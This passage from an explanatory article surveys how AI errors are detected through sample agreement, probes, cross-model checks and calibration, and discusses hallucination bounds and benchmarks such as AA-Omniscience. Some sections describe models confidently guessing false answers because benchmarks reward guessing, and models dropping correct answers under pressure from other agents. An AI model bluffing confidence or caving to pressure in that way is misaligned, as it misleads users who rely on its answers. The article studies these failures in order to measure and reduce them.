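If ten answers split into groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With a threshold of 0.5, the results for different splits would be:

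| Ten answers | Entropy (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | Passes |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 | Passes |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 | Flagged |
| All different | 2.30 | Flagged |

The formula does not depend on whether the answers are true. A nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.33 whether the nine answers are right or wrong, and ten identical wrong answers pass the check because their entropy is 0.

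The method assumes that a model without the right answer will guess, and that its guesses will vary. More samples help only if the model sometimes gives another answer. If it gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten samples will all agree on it. If it gives that answer 99.9% of the time, the chance is 99%.

The method can also raise false alarms. If the question asks for a port in Portugal, ten samples might name ten different ports, all correctly. And if the second model classifies "twelve days" and "from 3 to 15 March" as different in meaning, the entropy will be too high.

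### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as it. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Looking for disagreement between samples would therefore catch a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

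Some of the errors match popular misconceptions. When asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, a model repeatedly answered aluminium, a mistake also found on many blogs. The correct answer is magnesium. In other errors, a model confused two related ideas, such as a new moon and a full moon. Tan and colleagues offer these only as examples, since establishing the causes would require access to the training data.

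They then tested four ways of detecting errors on four models. The scores below are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

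Semantic entropy was almost bound to fail on the self-consistent errors, because the researchers had selected them for their lack of variation. Some correct answers vary, so the method often rates a correct answer as more doubtful than one of these errors, which explains scores below 0.5. The other rows are more informative because they suggest that repeated errors also look more like correct answers in the model's probabilities and activations.

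A model can even repeat a wrong answer when it is able to give the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied questions that a model could consistently answer correctly, but answered wrongly and with high certainty after a seemingly trivial change to the prompt. They found such cases in several models and datasets, and existing remedies worked less well on them than on other hallucinations. Sampling one prompt many times can therefore miss an error that another wording would reveal. Rewording won't always reveal it either, since they also report that these errors were consistent across prompts.

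### How well agreement predicts correctness

The largest of these studies of agreement as a confidence signal, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026), analysed 265,000 answers from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course collected the answers, drawing 50 samples for each question they tested. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

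Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 samples that gave the most common answer. Its rank correlation with whether that answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. (A rank correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means that two orderings match perfectly.) Agreement was therefore some evidence of correctness in every case, but weak evidence. The results on GPQA were:

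| Model | Average agreement | Most common answer correct | Wrong when at least 80% agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 79% | 58% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 48% |

The full GPT-4.1, the study's frontier model, had the highest agreement but was no more accurate than the mini version. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of the GPQA entries, but the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those, so that much agreement was not a safe basis for accepting answers automatically.

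GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is far behind current models, so the 48% is not an estimate for them. A smaller test, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions, found a similar pattern in newer Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.7 had high agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it had high agreement. Some GPQA questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key, which would inflate all these error rates.

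Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same content on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on only 35%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Shuffling the options between samples can reveal this bias, which stays hidden when all fifty samples use the same order.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Stopping once enough samples agreed reduced the number of samples per question from 50 to about 20, with the same error rate. This works even when the agreed answer is wrong, as long as more sampling would have led to the same answer.

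### What produces a wrong consensus

Fifty samples that agree on a wrong answer might seem to need a special explanation. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to test a simple one, which is that the model has a favourite wrong answer to each question and every sample is an independent draw from the same distribution. They proceeded as follows:

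1. Set aside one run of 50 samples. From the other runs on the same question, estimate how often the model is right and how it divides its wrong answers.
2. Simulate new runs by drawing 50 independent answers with those probabilities.
3. Keep the simulated runs in which the most common answer is wrong, and compare their average agreement with that of the real wrong runs.

If samples in real wrong runs agreed 80% of the time and samples in simulated wrong runs agreed 72% of the time, the simple explanation would account for 72/80 = 90% of the agreement. For the GPT-4.1 models, it accounted for 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Allowing the model's preferences to vary from run to run more than accounted for the remaining agreement on AIME. In a separate experiment on five open-weight models, the simple explanation accounted for essentially all the agreement on both benchmarks. The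 two experiments used different sampling procedures, so the difference between the GPT-4.1 models and the others may not be due to the models.

Fifty matching answers from one model measure its preference precisely, but they are not 50 independent pieces of evidence that the answer is true. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agreement is "graded evidence, not certification". They don't establish where the preferences come from.

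### Asking related questions

A user can widen the test by asking about things that should be true if the answer is. Suppose a model repeatedly says that the bridge from the guidebook opened in 1913, when it actually opened in 1931. If the user asks how old the bridge was in 1950, an answer of 37 would be consistent with the 1913 date, but an answer of 19 would contradict it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, turned the idea of related questions into a score called neighbour consistency. For each fact, they prepared about eight questions on closely connected facts, such as things it presupposes or implies. They sampled 30 answers to the main question and 10 to each neighbour. If p₀ is the share of correct answers to the main question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for its m neighbours, the score is

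S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

The second factor is the geometric mean of the neighbours' shares. If the main answer is always right and three neighbours have shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.36^(1/3) = 0.71. If the model never answers one of the neighbours correctly, the score is zero.

Computing the score requires an answer key for the main question and all its neighbours, because each p is a share of correct answers. Users therefore can't use the score to check whether an unverified answer is right, only to gauge how stable a model's answer is when someone has already confirmed it.

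The researchers developed it because a model that repeatedly answers a question correctly can still be easily misled. They found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples, then added misleading context to the prompts. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one case, the model had always correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after other agents in the prompt favoured that name.

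Facts with high neighbour consistency held up better in further tests with less interference. Xu and colleagues again used only questions that the models had answered correctly every time, and compared the 35% with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest. When the prompt included pressure from other agents, accuracy fell as follows:

| Model | Fall, high neighbour consistency | Fall, low neighbour consistency |
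|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 points | 25.7 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 points | 28.8 points |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3 points | 22.6 points |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7 points | 28.3 points |

These results also show why a changed answer should not be treated as a sign of error: all the original answers were correct, yet the models changed many of them. If an answer changes after a user asks "Are you sure?", the user can conclude only that it was fragile.

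A version of the score that needs no answer key could replace the share of correct answers with the share that gave the most common answer, and add a penalty for contradictions. Xu and colleagues did not test this version. It might catch a falsehood that the model had learned in isolation, like some of the planted facts that barely affected related beliefs. But it would give a perfect score to a coherent falsehood like the Port Tamsel strike.

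### The same model as writer and judge

Another way to widen the test is to have the model evaluate its own work. Many automated systems already use one call to a model to write a summary or a diagnosis, and another call to the same model to check whether the output is good enough to use.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measures how well a model's use of a concept when it produces something matches its use of that concept when it judges the result. For example, a model might be asked to write an ironic sentence and later to decide whether that sentence is ironic. If it rejects its own example, it has applied the concept in two different ways, and at least one of them is wrong.

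They tested ten leading models on 491 concepts and found large differences in consistency. They then compared the models on a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models tended to be more vulnerable to these mistakes. With only ten models, this association could have other causes, and it doesn't show that making a given model more consistent would make it worse. But it is a reason not to choose a model for medical work on the basis that it usually approves its own output.

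In *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, Brilliant (2026) points out that the value of a judge's approval depends on how often the judge also approves wrong answers. If it approves 99% of them, its approval can multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01. If 70% of a model's answers are right, this judge's approval raises the probability that an answer is right from 70% to at most 70.2%. A judge that approved 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would raise it to 88%.

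Repeating the judgement doesn't solve the problem if the judge has the same blind spots as the writer, because it will approve the same errors each time. Starting a new conversation may help a little, since it removes the influence of the reasoning that led to the answer, but it doesn't remove a false belief stored in the model's weights. Brilliant cites a study by Tsui in which 14 models often failed to correct errors in their own output, with an average failure rate of 64.5%, although they could correct identical errors when a user supplied them. This suggests giving the judge the answer as someone else's work, without the original reasoning.

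### Whether several models help

If one model repeats its errors, a different model might not share them. The evidence on this seems contradictory at first.

Tan and colleagues found little overlap between the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-7B and those of five other models. The other models made the same error just as consistently in 5% to 14% of cases on trivia questions and 13% to 29% on science questions.

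Other studies found much more agreement on wrong answers. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report that when several models answered a question from a mathematics benchmark wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Kim and colleagues, whom Zhang and colleagues cite, compared more than 350 models and found that two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. In Ding's test, GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance.

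These figures are shares of different totals. Tan and colleagues divide by all of one model's repeated errors, including those on questions the other model gets right. The other studies divide by only the questions that both models get wrong. Suppose model A makes 100 errors, and model B is also wrong on 40 of those questions and gives the same wrong answer as A on 24 of them. The overlap is 24% by the first measure and 60% by the second.

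For a user, the important figure is how often the two models are wrong when they agree, and that depends on how hard the questions are. Here are two invented sets of 1,000 questions, with the same 60% rate of shared answers when both models are wrong:

| | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is wrong | 100 | 500 |
| Both are right | 850 | 400 |
| Both are wrong | 40 | 400 |
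| Both give the same wrong answer | 24 | 240 |
| Error rate when they agree | 24 of 874 (3%) | 240 of 640 (38%) |

When two models agree, the error rate falls from 10% to 3% on the easier questions, but only from 50% to 38% on the harder ones. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of correctness on the harder questions, where users most need a reliable check.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested this directly with five open-weight models of 4 to 235 billion parameters. They collected 25 answers per question from each model, using yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. No method they tested for combining the answers was consistently more accurate than taking a single sample. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 made the answers more varied but changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

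One of the methods was designed for cases where the majority is wrong. Each respondent answers the question and predicts how others will answer, and the method picks the answer that is more popular than predicted. If 60% of people answer "yes" when asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, but respondents expected 75% to do so, the method correctly picks "no". The method works if an informed minority knows the truth and expects most people to get it wrong. Among the models, there was rarely such a minority. On the expert questions, choosing the opposite of the method's answer was right 80% of the time, while on the other sets the opposite did no better than chance.

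Shared training data probably explains some of the correlation, but it may not explain all. The researchers also gave models random strings of characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. These prompts had no correct answer, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Models may therefore agree on a multiple-choice question partly because they guess in similar ways.

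### Reading another model's activations

Tan and colleagues made better use of a second model by examining its activations instead of asking for its answer. Their cross-model probe works in three steps:

1. Give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, and record the second model's activations.
2. Train a probe on those activations with answers already labelled right or wrong. Train another on the first model's own activations.
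3. Combine the two error scores as (1 − λ) × s₁ + λ × s₂, where s₁ comes from the first model, s₂ comes from the second, and λ sets the second model's weight.

If the first probe gives an error score of 0.2, the second gives 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the combined score is 0.5. On self-consistent errors, adding the second probe raised AUCs from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. For Qwen2.5-7B's errors on science questions, Llama 3.1 70B helped slightly more than the similar-sized Qwen2.5-72B, which suggests choosing a second model from another family.

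The probe needs labelled answers and access to both models' activations, so people who can use the models only through a chat window can't use it. Like other truth probes, it might also detect what most people wrote rather than what is true.

### When models discuss the answer

Models answer less independently when they can see one another's answers. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu describes experiments from July 2026 in which a model answered a multiple-choice question, saw a summary of how other agents had voted, and answered again. A revision counted as harmful if the first answer was right and beneficial if the first answer was wrong.

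Blocking harmful revisions while allowing beneficial ones is no easier than determining whether the model's first answer was right, because a revision away from an answer is harmful exactly when that answer was right. The signals available from the models separated right from wrong first answers with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.89.

When groups of agents repeatedly revised their answers, the final answer depended heavily on whether most of the group was right at the start. On TruthfulQA, groups that began mostly right ended with the correct answer in 71% to 100% of cases, while groups that began mostly wrong did so in 0% to 32%. Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 made no difference. Groups made up of different models scored 60% to 66%, below the 71% to 77% their best member would have scored alone.

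Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they saw only vote counts, not arguments or evidence. Discussion might work better among stronger models that can point out a specific mistake. Hu recommends adding information, such as document search results, before agents revise their answers, and avoiding the appearance of a consensus. A unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one. Collecting every model's answer before any model sees another's at least preserves the disagreements.

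### Scoring repetition and correctness together

Google DeepMind's benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 24 November 2026) rewards consistency only when the answers are also right. It has 544 prompts, grouped into families of four closely related versions. Most people would find the prompts easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

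The exam compares what a model can do at least once with what it does every time. The top five of the 18 models tested were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and they solved every family when one success in repeated attempts was enough. When they had to succeed consistently across repeats and related versions, they averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score, 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). Across all 18 models, the gap between the family scores for succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

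Comparing a model's answers to the same question can separate occasional errors from stable ones. Suppose two models are each right on 97% of single attempts. The first fails at random, so it gets four attempts in a row right 89% of the time. The second always fails on the same 3% of questions, so it gets all four right 97% of the time. The second model looks more reliable, and on most questions it is, but repeating a question will never reveal its errors.

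The leading models' failures on this exam were mostly occasional, since they could solve every family at least once. Repeated sampling can therefore still detect errors in current models, at least on easy tasks. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

The researchers kept only starting prompts on which at least one of five models had failed in four attempts, so the scores overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Like neighbour consistency, the exam needs an answer key, so it measures a model's reliability before use and can't check a new answer.

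### When to rely on agreement

A user can estimate how much agreement is worth with a trial on questions from the same field:

1. Collect a few hundred questions whose answers someone has confirmed without the model. Include obscure subjects and common misconceptions.
2. Sample ten answers to each. Vary the wording, and shuffle the options if there are any.
3. Group the answers by meaning, and record the error rate at each level of agreement. The rate among unanimous answers matters most, because no threshold will flag them.
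4. Put the same questions to a model from another developer, without showing it the first model's answers. Record how often both are wrong when they agree.
5. Break down the remaining errors by subject and by likely source.

Suppose a publisher of railway guides runs this trial on 300 questions:

| Agreement among ten samples | Questions | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 200 | 16 (8%) |
| Seven to nine | 60 | 18 (30%) |
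| Six or fewer | 40 | 28 (70%) |

Checking the 100 questions without full agreement would find 46 of the 62 errors. The second model gives a different answer for 10 of the 16 unanimous errors and 9 of the 184 unanimous correct answers. Checking those 19 as well would leave 6 errors among the 181 unchecked answers, or about 3%.

The publisher then finds that 5 of the 6 errors are among 20 answers about branch lines that only one old guidebook describes. The error rate is 25% for those answers and under 1% for the other 161. These numbers are small, but the two groups may need different rules.

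Agreement is informative for the main lines, where the trial shows that errors usually vary between samples or between models. The publisher could accept agreed answers there if an error rate of about 1% is tolerable. For the branch lines, disagreement still shows that at least one answer is wrong, but agreement is not informative because both models may have learned the same mistake. The publisher should therefore look up every branch-line answer in railway records, however many samples agree. The same caution applies to popular misconceptions, questions that both models often get wrong, and any subject on which the models probably learned from the same few documents.

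## Scoring confidence and the choice to abstain

The publisher's trial produced an error rate for each level of agreement among samples. Error rates can be measured the same way for other measures of confidence, such as the percentage a model states or the probability of its tokens. If a model's confidence predicts its errors well, a user can accept the confident answers and look up the others, or the model can decline to answer when its confidence is low.

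### Measuring calibration

A calibration test has four steps:

1. Ask the model questions whose answers someone has confirmed, and record its confidence in each answer.
2. Sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%.
3. In each bin, compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. These comparisons make up a reliability table.
4. Average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. The result is the expected calibration error.

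Suppose the publisher collects 200 answers about railway history, and the model gives each one a confidence of either 90% or 60%:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.125. Most of it comes from the confident answers, which the publisher would be least likely to check.

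Chance also produces gaps. With 100 answers in a bin, the share of correct answers typically varies by 3 to 5 percentage points, so the gap of 0.05 could be due to chance, but the gap of 0.20 almost certainly isn't. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average error of about 0.03 on a test of this size, and the error would be larger with fewer answers per bin.

Opposite errors can cancel within a bin. If the model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. But if all 50 answers about main lines are right and only 30 of the 50 about branch lines are, the model is 20 points underconfident about main lines and 20 points overconfident about branch lines. A separate table for each subject would show both errors.

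### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A calibrated model can still often be wrong. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, compare calibration to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Similarly, a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero, although 40% of its answers are wrong.

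To help a user choose between answers, confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The AUC, used earlier for probes, is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. The publisher's table has 125 right answers and 75 wrong ones, which make 9,375 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 70 × 45 = 3,150 pairs and the wrong answer in 55 × 30 = 1,650. The other 4,575 are ties. The AUC is therefore (3,150 + 4,575/2) / 9,375 = 0.58, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

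The publisher could remove the calibration error by treating 90% as 70% and 60% as 55%, but the AUC would stay at 0.58 and 75 of the 200 answers would still be wrong. A model that gave every right answer 51% and every wrong answer 50% would be poorly calibrated, but a user who knew this could perfectly separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

Later training can damage calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, but less so after reinforcement learning.

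### Facts that appear only once

Part of the reason models give answers for which they have no basis is statistical, and it applies even if all the training text is true. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model will produce falsehoods at a rate at least close to the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. The result covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts.

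Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about someone whose birthday appears only once. If we remove a statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 contain no information about that person's birthday. Alan Turing used the same figure, the share of items that have appeared exactly once, to estimate how often the next item in a sample will be new. The number of birthdays that appear once therefore indicates how many others are missing from the text, and for those the model can only guess among 365 dates.

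A model that instead produced "I don't know" whenever it had no information would produce it far more often than it appears in the training text, because people who write about a birthday usually give the date. The model would then fail a basic calibration check, which takes all the responses the model assigns a probability above some threshold and compares how often they occur in the training text and in the model's output. The difference between these two frequencies is δ. If δ isn't zero, scaling the probabilities of those responses up or down could lower the training loss, so pretraining tends to keep δ small.

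Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, w is 364. With s = 0.20, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, so the bound gives no information. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most about 0.20 in the larger case, so the bound can't be much stronger.

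Real models follow the relationship only loosely. Miao and Kearns found that the weights of the two main factors, facts seen once and miscalibration, varied considerably with model type, model size and data, so they treat the bound as a qualitative guide.

The theory offers little protection against a coherent falsehood. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, Kalai and Vempala's framework counts a statement as a fact if it could occur in the kind of documents the model learns from, so it has no separate notion of truth. By that definition the Port Tamsel strike is a fact, and since hundreds of documents repeat its date, the bound doesn't predict that the model will be unsure of it. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes the training text contains only valid ones. Kalai and colleagues expect false text to raise error rates further, but they leave it out of the formal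 analysis.

A model's errors about rare facts often vary between attempts, so repeating the question can expose them. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to give a date only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Generating answers and recognising them

The 2025 paper also derives a more general bound by comparing two tasks, generating valid statements and recognising them. If a model's probabilities don't separate valid statements from errors, the model will also generate errors. In the argument for a model without prompts, v is the number of valid statements and e is the number of plausible errors.

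1. Make a test in which half the items are statements drawn from the training text, all valid, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/e. Let m be the share of items that this rule classifies wrongly. Then 2m is the share of the valid items it rejects plus the share of the errors it accepts.
2. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/e. If the rule accepts k of the e errors, the model therefore generates an accepted error with a probability of at least k/e, which is also the share of errors that the rule accepts.
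3. The share of valid items that the rule rejects differs by at most δ from how often the model itself generates a rejected statement. Some of those generated statements are errors. The others are valid, but there are at most v of them, each with a probability of at most 1/e, so they contribute at most v/e.
4. Adding the two shares gives 2m ≤ error rate + v/e + δ, or

error rate ≥ 2m − v/e − δ.

Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so v/e is about 0.003. If m is 0.10 and δ is 0.02, the model must generate errors at least 17.7% of the time. If the model can't distinguish right dates from wrong ones at all, m is close to 0.5, and almost every date it generates is wrong.

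This bound also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. Language models of the 1980s often predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", so it can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two beginnings are equally common and only the matching pronoun counts as right, the model makes an error at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

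Current models can have similar limits on particular tasks. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word and found the one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to the models, since spelling out the word avoids the problem of text being divided into tokens of several letters, which more facts about the word would not have solved.

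### Tests that give no credit for abstaining

Developers train chat models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this stage because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining scores.

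Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses on those 30, with a 10% chance of being right each time. On average, it scores 73 and gives 27 false answers. A developer choosing by score would pick the model that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade each answer, or each part of it, as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that includes a falsehood. A model used as a grader may also mark a confident guess as correct.

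They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, with these points for each response:

- 1 for a right answer
- −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer
- 0 for "I don't know"

If p is the chance that an answer is right, answering is worthwhile when its average score is above zero:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

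| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A user can choose t from the cost of a mistake. If a wrong date in the railway guide costs the publisher four times what a right one is worth, the penalty should be 4 and the threshold 4/5 = 0.8. This assumes that abstaining costs nothing. If looking up a date costs half what a right answer is worth, answering is better when p − 4(1 − p) > −0.5, which lowers the threshold to 0.7.

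The rule works only if the model's confidence is close to its real accuracy. In the publisher's table, a model using t = 0.75 would give the 100 answers in which it has 90% confidence and decline the others. It would expect to score 90 − 10 × 3 = 60 points, but only 70 of the answers are correct, so it would actually score 70 − 30 × 3 = −20. After correcting its confidence from 90% to 70%, it would decline every question and score 0.

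Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions. A test can then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check that the share of the model's answers that are right is always above the threshold. A model that always abstained would never fail this check, so a test also needs to count how many questions the model answers. Kalai and colleagues also want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a few specialised hallucination tests would have little influence if the main benchmarks kept rewarding guessing.

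### AA-Omniscience

At least one prominent benchmark now penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declined questions count as zero. A model therefore does best by answering whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

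At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer to a difficult question than a right one. The highest accuracy on a later version of the company's results page was 56%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a harder version without the questions that had become too easy. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, the best model is Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. It declined or only partially answered the other 9% or so.

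The page also lists a hallucination rate for each model, which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted).

For Claude Fable 5.2, this is roughly 12/21, or 57%. The percentage covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It gave a wrong answer to more than half of these, and abstained or answered in part on the rest.

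Two invented models show how different the measures can be:

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 8 | 2 | 82 | 80% | 8% |
| Model B | 40 | 3 | 57 | 37 | 5% | 7% |

The two models are almost equally likely to be wrong when they answer, although their hallucination rates are 75 points apart. Model A's rate is higher mainly because it answers so many questions correctly, which leaves few in the rate's denominator. The last column is the most useful for deciding whether to accept an answer, as long as the user's questions resemble those in the test.

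Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate on the real benchmark, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. A low rate therefore doesn't require much knowledge, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

Scores on the public and private questions were almost the same across 86 models, with an average difference of 0.2 points. This suggests that models have gained little from seeing the public questions in training. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience as one of the nine tests in the company's main ranking of models. Wrong answers can now lower a model's position on a widely used leaderboard, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for.

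### Full Fact's daily questions

Members of the public rarely ask a chatbot benchmark questions with one short answer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested questions closer to everyday use by putting the same ones to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from this 2026 benchmark, its staff assessed the repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They used five criteria:

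- factuality
- transparency, which includes expressing uncertainty
- timeliness
- consistency over time and between different wordings
- civic responsibility, such as balance on political questions

Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. The chatbots sometimes presented outdated rules or figures as current. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A few answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Because there were only 22 questions, the results are more useful for identifying kinds of error than for estimating how common they are.

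Letting a chatbot say "I don't know" would not fix all of these faults. A chatbot that knows the English rule should give it and add that Scotland may differ. Outdated answers are a harder case for calibration. The model may have learned an old benefit rate from many documents that were accurate when written, so its high confidence would have been justified at the time. A calibration test from last year would count that answer as right.

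Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports that, in an earlier trial, chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. Full Fact has also reported that xAI's chatbot Grok identified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested large language models on more than 22,000 questions about public services and compared their answers with the government's website. It found that accuracy varied greatly and that giving the models examples to follow made their answers shorter and less accurate. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the models also rarely admitted that they didn't know. The institute warns that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems because they miss signs of an error or trust the system more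 than their own judgement.

### Familiar names

Researchers can partly observe the internal mechanism that leads a chat model to decline a question. In 2025 Anthropic studied it in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing how patterns in the model's activations affect one another. One pattern, which leads the model to decline, is active by default when a user asks a question. When the model recognises a name, another pattern becomes active and suppresses the first.

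When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognised the name and answered basketball. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, it declined to answer. The researchers then artificially activated the pattern for familiar names, and the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

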